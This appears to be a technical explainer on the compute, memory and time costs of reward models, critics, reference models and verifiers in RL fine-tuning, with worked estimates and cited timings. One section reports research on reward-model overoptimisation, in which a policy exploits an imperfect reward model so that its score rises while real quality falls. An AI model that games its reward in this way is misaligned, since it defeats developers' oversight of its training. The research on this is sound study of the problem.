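# The Compute Cost of Reward Models, Critics and Verifiers in RL Fine-Tuning

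## Where the compute goes in one step of RL fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model generates outputs, something scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to make chat assistants helpful and to keep them within safety rules. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, they have also used it to train models that reason at length before answering.

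The scores may come from a neural network trained on human comparisons of outputs, a program that checks an answer, or a second language model that grades the output against written criteria. Some methods add a network that predicts the score before the output is complete. These components bring human preferences, safety policies and standards of correctness into training, and they all use processors, memory, time and money. A developer on a fixed budget who spends more on each score gets fewer scores or fewer training steps, so the cost of these components affects how much oversight the developer can afford.

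### The calls in one step

RL fine-tuning repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times. The model being trained, called the policy or actor, receives a batch of prompts and writes one or more outputs for each, token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Each complete output is a rollout; for a model that uses tools, a rollout is a whole episode of actions and results. A scorer gives every rollout a reward, usually a single number. The training software uses the rewards to compute advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout or token did than a baseline expectation. If the baseline for a mathematics problem is 0.25, a correct rollout with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 0.75, and a wrong one with a reward of 0 has an advantage of −0.25. The optimiser then updates the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages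 less probable.

Supervised training uses examples that already exist, but in RL each update changes the policy and makes its old rollouts stale. As Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, the developer therefore has to keep spending compute on new ones.

The source of the baseline makes a large difference to the bill. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RL from human feedback, normally trains a separate network to supply it. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, divide a PPO step into six calls on four networks:

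1. The policy generates the rollouts.
2. The reward model, a network trained on comparisons between outputs, reads each finished rollout and gives it one score.
3. The critic, or value network, reads the same text and predicts the final reward at every token.
4. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, computes a probability for every token, so that training can penalise the policy for drifting away from it.
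5. The policy trains on the results.
6. The critic trains on them too.

The reward model, critic and reference model can each process a finished rollout in a single pass, because all of its tokens already exist. Generation takes one pass for each new token.

The reward model stays frozen while the critic keeps training. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a frozen reward model keeps the training target fixed, whereas the critic estimates the reward the current policy will earn, which changes as the policy does.

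Many recent systems use fewer networks. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with the average reward of several rollouts from the same prompt. A checking program can replace the reward model. Some developers also drop the reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that training stayed stable without the drift penalty.

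### Counting operations and bytes

A forward pass runs text through a network once. For each token, the network multiplies nearly every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a network with P parameters performs about 2PT operations to read T tokens. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. Besta and colleagues estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a full training pass takes about 6PT operations.

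The running example is a policy with 8 billion parameters that trains on 1,024 rollouts of 4,000 tokens at every step. The batch holds about 4.1 million tokens, so 1PT (the policy's parameters times the tokens in the batch) is about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The setup that uses the least compute has no critic, no reference model and a reward that takes almost no compute to calculate, such as one from a program that compares final answers. Generating the rollouts takes 2PT. Another forward pass over the finished text takes 2PT more and records the "old" log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the policy gave its own tokens before the update. The algorithm compares these with the new log-probabilities to limit how far a single update can move the policy. The update itself takes 6PT, for a total of 10PT.

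A critic the same size as the policy adds 2PT for its predictions and 6PT for its training, or 8PT in total. A reward model of that size adds 2PT, and the reference model adds another 2PT.

| Network (8 billion parameters each) | Work in one step | Operations | Model state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | generation 2PT, old log-probabilities 2PT, update 6PT | 10PT | 128 GB |
| Critic | prediction 2PT, update 6PT | 8PT | 128 GB |
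| Reward model | scoring 2PT | 2PT | 16 GB |
| Reference model | log-probabilities 2PT | 2PT | 16 GB |
| All four (PPO) | | 22PT | 288 GB |

Mei and colleagues' six calls total 20PT because the generation call returns the log-probabilities along with the text. Other systems compute the log-probabilities in a separate pass. Generation and training usually run on different software, and Gholipour and colleagues note that the two can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even with identical weights, which distorts the update.

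These approximate counts leave out the part of the attention mechanism whose compute grows with the length of the text. According to Besta and colleagues' formula, that part adds about 7% to a forward pass of the running example at 4,000 tokens and more than 50% at 32,000. The counts also cover only one training pass over each batch. Every further pass over the same rollouts adds 6PT for the policy and 6PT for a full-size critic. The helper networks can also be smaller than the policy. Mei and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter policy with a critic and a reward model of about 7 billion each. At that ratio the critic adds 0.8PT and the reward model 0.2PT, and the four-network total falls from 22PT to about 13PT.

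The usual figure for memory in mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser is 16 bytes per parameter. It goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, but the optimiser keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters. For each parameter, the 16-bit weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, the 32-bit copy takes 4, and Adam's two running averages take 8 in total. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this convention. A frozen network needs only its 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter.

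In the running example, the policy alone therefore occupies 128 GB, and the four PPO networks together occupy 288 GB. The critic adds 128 GB, while the frozen reward and reference models add 16 GB each. Frozen networks are also easier to shrink or move elsewhere, because they have no gradients or optimiser state.

Training can take fewer than 16 bytes per parameter. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 10 for a common variant of Adam with 16-bit running averages, or 12 with the 16-bit working weights that its count leaves out. At 12 bytes, the running example needs 96 GB without a critic and 224 GB with all four networks. Both totals are about a quarter lower than at 16 bytes, and the ratio between them barely changes.

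### Why equal operations take unequal time

Generation usually takes the most time in a step, although it accounts for only 2PT of the 10PT operations. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for GRPO steps on an 8-billion-parameter policy learning mathematics on 32 GPUs. The average step took 185.3 seconds, of which generation took 133.6, the log-probability pass 17.9 and the update 31.4. Generation took more than seven times as long as the log-probability pass, which involves about the same number of operations, and more than four times as long as the update, which involves three times as many.

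Generating rollouts is slow because a model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the whole network from memory, and it uses each weight for only two operations. Suppose a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second and reads 3 terabytes of memory a second, figures of the right order of magnitude for current data-centre chips. It would take about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights in the running example, but only 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If that GPU wrote its rollouts one after another, the batch of 4.1 million tokens would take about six hours, although the arithmetic alone would take less than three minutes. A scoring or training pass avoids this delay because it can process the tokens of a finished rollout together, so they share one reading of the weights.

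Generation software recovers much of the loss by generating many rollouts at once, so that each read of the weights produces one token for every rollout in progress. Memory limits how much this helps. For each rollout, the GPU stores a cache of intermediate results for all the tokens so far and must read it back to generate each new token. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 configuration that Mei and colleagues used, the cache takes up about half a gigabyte for a 4,000-token rollout. A GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold the weights and about 120 such caches. When all of them are full, generating the next token for every rollout requires reading nearly 80 GB, which takes about 26 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 5 milliseconds. *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth, consumed by constantly loading weights and caches, as the main limit on generation speed.

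Uneven rollout lengths slow generation further. *EfficientRollout* (2026) followed one batch on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: half of the rollouts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. Near the end of such a batch, the chips are generating only a few rollouts and lose the benefit of working in parallel. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in two generation processes. One produced 1,453 tokens a second with 24 rollouts in progress, while the other produced 103 with only one left. Moving five rollouts from the first process to the second would raise their combined output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens a second, with no change in the operations per token.

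Some techniques cut the time while adding operations. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the policy checks all the predictions in one pass, discarding the text after the first wrong one. The draft model and the discarded checks add arithmetic, but they use capacity that would otherwise be idle while the chip waits for memory. With this method, Iso and colleagues cut generation from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds, and accuracy followed the same course as before. Better software can save even more time. When Mei and colleagues tested a policy of roughly 8 billion parameters on 16 GPUs, generating the same number of tokens took 104.6 seconds in a conventional set-up, 44.2 after they reduced the overhead of launching work on the GPUs, and 16.3 after they also changed how the GPUs shared the model.

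Other measurements also find that generation takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, but they differ on how much larger. In the PPO-style runs of Wang and colleagues, which use all four networks, generation took more than 68.4% of the total time but only roughly a tenth of the operations. Gholipour and colleagues collect estimates of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time from earlier work, with the highest for long outputs, but found only 49% and 58% in their own tests, where responses were shorter. The share can also change within one project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a reasoning model for Cantonese, reports that generation took 37% of the time in a first 150-step stage with an 8-billion-parameter policy, and 80.8% of the median step in a 400-step run, as the reasoning traces grew longer.

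Energy measurements show a similar split. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured power draw throughout the development of Olmo 3. The post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model consisted of a small preference-tuning stage followed by RL, and rollout generation used 87% of the energy for the two stages combined. The GPUs that generated rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while those that trained the policy drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent most of their time waiting for rollouts. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, over twice the length in the running example, so generation's share of the energy would probably be lower in that example.

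Generation does not have to hold up the whole step. Besta and colleagues observe that scoring can begin on finished rollouts while longer ones are still being generated. Developers can also train the policy on one batch while it generates the next, though the rollouts then come from a slightly older version of the policy. When Iso and colleagues ran their 8-billion-parameter model this way, with three times as many machines generating as training, the training machines spent only 10.4 seconds of a 75-second step waiting for rollouts.

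### Operations, memory, waiting time and money

A reward model, critic or verifier therefore uses at least four resources, and it can use a lot of one and little of another. The number of operations depends on the method and the sizes of the networks. Memory determines how many GPUs a developer needs before training can start. Waiting time is how much the part adds to the elapsed time. The money spent depends on how many GPUs the developer reserves and for how long, plus any payments to human labellers and outside services.

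Waiting time is the hardest to predict from the others. Gholipour and colleagues write the duration of a step whose phases run in sequence as the sum of the time spent generating rollouts, evaluating rewards, updating the policy, and copying the new weights to the generation software. Evaluating rewards can take almost no time. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, or about 11 seconds in total. It can also take a long time without using a GPU, for instance when a program must run a large test suite on every rollout. The *Olmo 3* team paid for a commercial cloud service to run its code tests so that checking would not block training.

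When generation and training overlap, the time for a step is less than the sum of the two. In one representative *Olmo 3* run, generation set the length of each step at about 1,000 seconds, and training occupied only 125 of them. A critic's 8PT might well have fitted into the trainers' idle time without lengthening the step. Its memory would have been harder to fit, because a full-size critic for a 32-billion-parameter policy adds another 512 GB of model state, and the team was already using the smallest arrangement of GPUs that could hold the policy. On such a run the critic mainly adds memory, whereas on a system that runs every call in turn it also adds time.

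The cost of RL fine-tuning depends more on how many GPU-hours are reserved than on how much work the GPUs do. During RL on the 32-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Olmo 3, generation and training each took 2,853 GPU-hours, according to Morrison and colleagues, but generation used 4.7 times as much energy. A developer who rents GPUs by the hour pays the same for both. Large projects now buy hardware mostly for generation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes runs with up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generation. RL can also take up most of a smaller project's training compute. The RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, compared with 327 for all the other training stages combined.

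All of this work recurs at every step. Other work happens once, before the run begins: collecting human comparisons and training a reward model on them, writing test cases, or discarding prompts that are too easy to teach the policy anything. *Olmo 3* generated eight rollouts per prompt to find the easy ones for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the running example, doing the same for 100,000 prompts would take as much generation as 781 training steps, or about 1,560PT. Over a run of 1,000 steps, that adds roughly 1.6PT per step, nearly as much as a full-size reward model. The addition is smaller if several runs share the filtered prompts, and *Olmo 3* did reuse them as the starting point for its 32-billion-parameter model.

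Morrison and colleagues found that of the roughly 1.4 million GPU-hours that went into RL for Olmo 3, more than 90% went to trial runs, failed runs, and comparisons of reward designs and settings during development. This makes it useful to share a finished test suite or reward model across trials, whereas a critic or a slow judge adds compute to every step of each trial that includes it.

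## The reward model and critic in InstructGPT

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with all four networks of a PPO step, but the reward model and critic were much smaller than the largest policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. For every policy size, the reward model and critic had 6 billion parameters each.

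### From rankings to a reward model

About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements by ranking between four and nine outputs for each prompt, which is quicker than judging pairs one at a time. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 training prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties.

The reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 network. The team replaced its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Training then pushes the scores of preferred outputs above those of rejected ones. For a prompt x, the loss on one comparison is

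loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a labeller would choose the first output. If the preferred output scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the team afterwards shifted all the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

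Ouyang and colleagues saved compute by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into one batch, so each output needed only one forward pass. In a ranking of nine, each output appears in eight comparisons and would need eight forward passes if the pairs were shuffled into a single list. The grouping also stopped the model from overfitting.

Training a reward model of this size takes little compute. If every prompt had nine outputs, and each prompt and output together filled the 2,000-token limit, one pass over the data would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a quarter of a petaflop/s-day (the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). The trained model predicted the choices of contractors whose data it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

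### Why the reward model and critic had 6 billion parameters

Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could predict preferences slightly better, but their training was less stable, which was also a problem for the critic because it starts as a copy of the reward model. PPO would also have needed much more compute with a reward model and critic of that size. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably across a wide range of settings and led to equally strong policies.

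InstructGPT's critic and reward model each had 6 billion parameters, compared with the policy's 175 billion. The smaller size reduces the critic's compute from 8PT to 0.27PT and the reward model's from 2PT to 0.07PT. Together they add about 3.4% to a 10PT step, whereas full-size versions would add 100%. The reference model was a full-size copy of the policy, so it used 2PT, nearly six times as much compute as the critic and reward model combined. The small critic and reward model need 108 GB of memory for model state, while full-size ones would need 3,150 GB.

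For the smallest policy, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the same reward model and critic add about 46PT of compute to a 10PT step. Ouyang and colleagues accepted this partly because keeping the two networks the same made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

The running example, with its 8-billion-parameter policy, can therefore copy either the absolute size of InstructGPT's reward model and critic or their size relative to the policy.

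| Size of reward model and critic (each) | Added to a 10PT step | Added model state |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (same as the policy) | 10PT | 144 GB |
| 6 billion (InstructGPT's size) | 7.5PT | 108 GB |
| 0.27 billion (InstructGPT's ratio) | 0.34PT | 4.9 GB |

Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model and 60 for the RL stage, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The RL stage took 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

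PPO itself probably used only a small part of the 60 petaflop/s-days. To keep the policy from getting worse at standard language tasks, the team mixed ordinary text prediction into the RL updates, using eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 rollouts. If each example filled the 2,000-token context window, this would have taken about 50 petaflop/s-days, leaving about 10 for PPO. On that estimate, the small reward model and critic used about 0.3. Full-size ones would have added about 8, nearly doubling the compute for PPO but increasing the total for the stage by only 13%.

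### What a small reward model risks

RL pushes a policy towards any output that scores well, including outputs that the reward model overrates. After enough training, the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this depends on the size of the reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label preferences instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

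The true score, as given by the stand-in, first rose and then fell. For RL it followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The coefficient α was nearly the same for every reward model, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With a smaller β, the policy can move further before more training does harm, and it reaches a higher peak.

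Policy size mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model, the true score peaked at almost the same distance. This suggests that a reward model's size matters more than its ratio to the policy, which would help explain why 6 billion parameters were enough for a 175-billion-parameter policy. It also makes the last row of the table a risky choice, because a reward model with 0.27 billion parameters would be easier to exploit than one with 6 billion. However, the comparison covered only two policy sizes, both far below 175 billion parameters.

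Larger policies seem to gain less from this kind of training. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average improvement with a 32-billion-parameter reward model fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Gains also shrank when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so an undersized reward model cannot fully explain the decline. A larger policy starts out better and has less room to improve.

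InstructGPT's other defence against over-optimisation was a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier, although they warn that the result may depend heavily on training settings. If the result holds more widely, a developer who can tell when to stop training may not need a reference model, which uses 2PT of compute per step.

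More comparisons also make a reward model harder to exploit, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved after that, with larger ones generally improving faster. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the test to 300,000 comparisons, using reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans. The best attainable gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 11%. A plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well and also implies steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished outputs instead of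 training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested in RL.

### Collecting comparisons again as the policy changes

A reward model learns from the outputs of one policy and then scores the outputs of another, because training changes the policy. One way to keep the reward model up to date is to continue collecting comparisons during RL. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the reward model was retrained 19 times during a run of 2 million rollouts. Three quarters of the additional labels were scheduled for the first half of the run, and training paused whenever the labellers fell behind, which could leave the GPUs idle. The fresh labels were important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks such as writing in a given style.

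Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies, but Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the cycle of collection and training indefinitely. Meta repeated this cycle for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators delivered more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and the team collected new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise degrade quickly.

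*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how chat models were repeatedly retrained in production, reports this loss of accuracy. On batches of comparisons collected after their training, reward models predicted the preferred output only about 55–60% of the time for static chat data and 50–55% for interactive chats. Guessing would give 50% on both. After a batch was added to the training data, one reward model reached 74% on its static data and 67% on its interactive chats.

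Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much retraining the reward model helps. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final true score is βd log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so if every round needs the same number of new labels, each further gain of that size takes twice as many new labels as the one before. Smaller reward models benefit more from retraining because their β is larger. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

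Compute is a minor part of this recurring cost. Fully training InstructGPT's reward model 20 times would take at most about 5 petaflop/s-days by the estimate above. The labels take more time and money, and to save on labeling, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. Some developers later used language models to write preference labels. DeepSeek cited the burden of retraining among its reasons for leaving neural reward models out of R1's reasoning training.

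### Hydra-RLHF and the memory problem of 2023

Before GRPO made it common to drop the critic, *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described a way to keep all four networks in less memory. It used a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy and helper networks of the same size. It started from LoRA, which freezes a network and trains only small matrices added to its layers. Switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into its reference model, and the critic back into the reward model it started from. Two stored networks can therefore serve as all four, which saved about 20% of the memory.

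The full Hydra-RLHF method stores only one network. Before RL, this network learns both to write answers and to score them, with a separate output layer for each task. During PPO, one set of LoRA matrices turns it into the policy and another turns it into the critic. With both sets switched off, it computes the reward and the reference probabilities together, which also saves one forward pass over the batch. The networks took up about 16 GB on each GPU, compared with 53 GB for ordinary LoRA training and an estimated 112 GB for full PPO.

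Most of the speedup came from using the freed memory for larger batches. Hydra-RLHF could process four samples at a time, while ordinary LoRA training could process one. The time for generation and scoring fell from 17.2 to 4.9 seconds per sample, while the update stayed at about 1.5 seconds. Larger batches speed up generation because each read of the weights serves more rollouts.

Sharing did not hurt quality at 7 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hydra-RLHF had an average expected win rate of 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary LoRA training. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hydra-RLHF scored lower than LoRA, 52.3% to 56.6%, possibly because the smaller network lacked the capacity for both tasks. When Santacroce and colleagues also shared one set of matrices between the policy and critic, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell to 46.5%, below that of the model before RL,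 and training became unstable.

The design suits developers who want a full-size reward model but have little memory. It would have saved little memory for the largest InstructGPT policy, whose critic and reward model took up only a few per cent as much memory as the policy. The reward model is also harder to retrain because it shares its frozen weights with the policy. To update it after the policy has drifted, a developer would have to repeat the joint training stage or store a separate network.

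### Timing a reward model against other reward sources

More recently, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much time a reward model adds when there is no critic. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on eight A800 GPUs and changed only the source of the reward. Prompts and responses could each be up to 1,024 tokens long. The baseline used random numbers as rewards, which take almost no time to generate.

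| Reward source | Seconds per step | Increase over random | Average on five open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 121.56 | – | 11.0 |
| BLEU (word overlap with a reference answer) | 122.38 | 0.67% | 23.8 |
| RLVRR (keyword and style checks by program) | 122.42 | 0.71% | 31.1 |
| Generative reward model (GPT-4o-mini with a checklist) | 128.92 | 6.05% | 28.3 |
| RLPR (the policy's own probability for a reference answer) | 129.38 | 6.43% | 27.5 |
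| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 131.62 | 8.28% | 28.8 |

The reward model was 2.7 times the size of the policy, so scoring took about 5.3PT of compute, or 44% of the 12PT that the policy and a reference model need. Scoring made the training step only 8% longer, because the reward model processes a response's tokens in parallel, while generation produces them one at a time.

RLVRR, Jiang and colleagues' own method, was faster because it did the heavy computation before training. GPT-4o-mini wrote reference answers, keywords and small checking programs for 10,000 prompts, for $21.36 in total. BLEU was just as fast but produced a much weaker policy.

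The percentages may not carry over to other systems. Changing the reward changes what the policy writes, and Jiang and colleagues observed that the reward model kept favouring longer responses. Some of the reward model's extra ten seconds may therefore have been spent on generation rather than scoring. The figure for the generative reward model includes only the time spent waiting for GPT-4o-mini, not the compute used on OpenAI's hardware or the fees. Running a judge on the training GPUs would take up some of their memory and processor time.

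The reward model's share of step time could shrink in runs with long reasoning traces. Scoring time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but generation time often grows faster because a few very long responses delay the whole batch. Faster generation software would increase the share, since the same ten seconds of scoring would be a larger part of a shorter step.

Iso and colleagues' GRPO timings give a rough estimate of how much a full-size reward model would slow the running example. Their log-probability pass took 17.9 seconds and needs about as many operations as scoring, so running a reward model after it on the same GPUs would lengthen their 185-second step by about 10%.

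## A full-size critic timed in a PPO run

OpenAI kept the compute for InstructGPT's critic low by making it about a thirtieth the size of the largest policy. PPO's default design uses a critic as large as the policy, and *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for every part of such a run. The policy and critic were 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on mathematics with eight A100 GPUs, and a program checked the final answers. Each step processed 1,024 rollouts containing about 3.9 million tokens, nearly as large a batch as in the running example, with networks half the size. The run had no reward model or reference model, so the critic was the only addition to the step that uses the least compute.

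### What the critic learns

Like a reward model, a critic is a language model with a different last layer, but it outputs a number at every token. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that even a larger version of that layer, with 101 outputs per token, has only about 0.006% as many parameters as the rest of a 7-billion-parameter model. A critic therefore takes about as much compute as the language model underneath.

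In Li and colleagues' run, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Training pushes the critic to predict this final reward at every token, by minimising

loss = ( V(prompt, first t tokens) − r )²

where V is the prediction and r is the final reward. Suppose the policy would complete a certain half-written solution correctly 70% of the time. The target is then 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the others, and the prediction with the lowest average error is 0.7. A well-trained critic thus estimates the probability that a partial output will end in success.

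The advantage of each token is r − V. The prediction V changes as the solution develops, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages.

The training software must run a scoring pass with the critic to get the predictions it uses to compute advantages. It must also update the critic at every step, because the critic's predictions would otherwise become too low as the policy improves.

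A more efficient program could combine some of this work. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which tests whether a critic improves learning enough to be worth using, assumes in its compute estimates that one forward pass serves both the critic's predictions and its update. Li and colleagues ran two separate passes.

### Where the 582 seconds went

The median PPO step took 582 seconds.

| Part of the step | Operations | Median seconds | Share of the step |
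|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2PT | 181 | 31% |
| Old log-probabilities | 2PT | 43 | 7% |
| Critic's predictions | 2PT | 38 | 7% |
| Policy update | 6PT | 160 | 27% |
| Critic update | 6PT | 151 | 26% |
| Advantages and copying weights | – | 6 | 1% |
| Whole step | 18PT | 582 | |

The critic's predictions and update together took 189 seconds, about a third of the step. The critic accounts for 8PT of the step's 18PT operations, or 44%, but its share of the time was smaller because generation is slow for its number of operations. Without generation, the critic accounts for half of the operations and 47% of the time, so the operation count is a good guide to the time taken by everything except generation.

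The updates took about four times as long as the forward passes, rather than the three times expected from the table. Li and colleagues saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds another forward pass, which raises each update from 6PT to 8PT for both the policy and the critic.

The critic's share shrinks when rollouts are longer. In *ReDiPPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed PPO on two other 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. With responses of up to 8,192 tokens, the critic took 389 of the step's 1,840 seconds, or 21%. With responses of up to 32,768 tokens, it took 1,688 of 9,629 seconds, or 18%. Generation took 56% of the step in the first case and 62% in the second.

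In both of these runs, as in Li and colleagues', the critic took 46–48% of the time not spent on generation. As a rough rule, then, a full-size critic nearly doubles the time for everything except generation in systems that run every call in turn. If generation took 80% of a PPO step, the critic would take about 9% of the step.

One of the other passes in Li and colleagues' run, which computed the old log-probabilities, was unnecessary. They updated the policy only once per batch, so the update computed the same numbers anyway. They kept the pass to make all their runs comparable. Without it, the step would have been shorter, and the critic would have taken about 35% of it.

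They used a single update per batch to keep training stable. Among 74 of their runs, 23 of the 29 with several updates per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 with one. The runs also differed in other settings, including the batch size and the reward, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference.

### Freezing the critic and using it as the reward

In Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), Li and colleagues froze a critic that ordinary PPO had already trained, then continued to train the policy with that critic as the only source of reward. The critic's prediction at the last token, after a correction described below, becomes the reward, while its predictions at earlier tokens remain the baseline. If a rollout reaches the length limit before finishing, the last prediction estimates whether it would have succeeded. A single forward pass produces all of these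 predictions.

This can work only if the critic's predictions distinguish good rollouts from bad ones. Across all problems, the frozen critic scored a correct rollout above a wrong one 96% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from giving higher scores on easy problems. When Li and colleagues compared only rollouts for the same problem, the figure was 84%.

Freezing the critic removed its 151-second update and left the other parts almost unchanged. Step time fell from 582 to 421 seconds, and a 300-step run fell from 388 to 281 GPU-hours. The answer checker, which was also dropped, had taken too little time to appear in the breakdown, so a developer who froze the critic but kept the checker would save nearly as much.

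The memory saving is less clear. At 16 bytes per parameter, the trained critic holds 64 GB of model state, and a frozen one holds 8 GB. Across eight GPUs, the difference is 7 GB each. The software reserved 9.4 GB less memory per GPU, down from 32.4 to 23.0. Li and colleagues attribute the additional 2.4 GB to intermediate results from the critic's backward pass. However, peak allocated memory fell by only 3.1 GB, from 22.0 to 18.9, which their accounting does not explain.

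RFPO's accuracy was close to PPO's, but the experiment was a weak test because neither method improved the policy much. The starting policy averaged 40.0% on four benchmarks. After 300 steps, PPO reached 41.8% and RFPO 41.1%. A third version, in which the answer checker supplied the reward for a random half of the rollouts, reached 41.3%. Each figure comes from one checkpoint, and the differences are too small to rank the methods. All the experiments used mathematics problems and models of one size, so it is unclear how well a frozen critic would work on other tasks or at other model sizes.

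### How many runs repay the preparation

Training the critic took 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which used 901 GPU-hours. Accuracy tests during training used another 38, for a total of 939. Each later run saves 107 GPU-hours, so it takes about nine runs to save as much compute as the preparation used.

That calculation attributes all the preparation compute to the critic, although the same PPO run also produced the starting policy. Li and colleagues took the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, so a developer who needed the starting policy anyway would only have to run the last 100 steps in addition. At the measured speed, these took about 129 GPU-hours, and the second run would save enough compute to offset them.

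Nine runs is not many for a large project, since most of the RL compute for Olmo 3 went to trials and failed runs. But the saving depends on reusing the critic. A developer who changed the subject matter or moved to a much stronger policy might have to train a new one.

The name "reward-free" describes only the later stage. During preparation, the critic learned from 563,200 rollouts that the answer checker had labelled as right or wrong, nearly twice the 307,200 labels used in an ordinary 300-step PPO run. Avoiding further labels saves very little in mathematics, where a program can check an answer almost instantly. Avoiding them would save more if each one required a long test suite or a human expert, but then collecting the first half a million could take too much time or money.

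### Why the raw score failed as a reward

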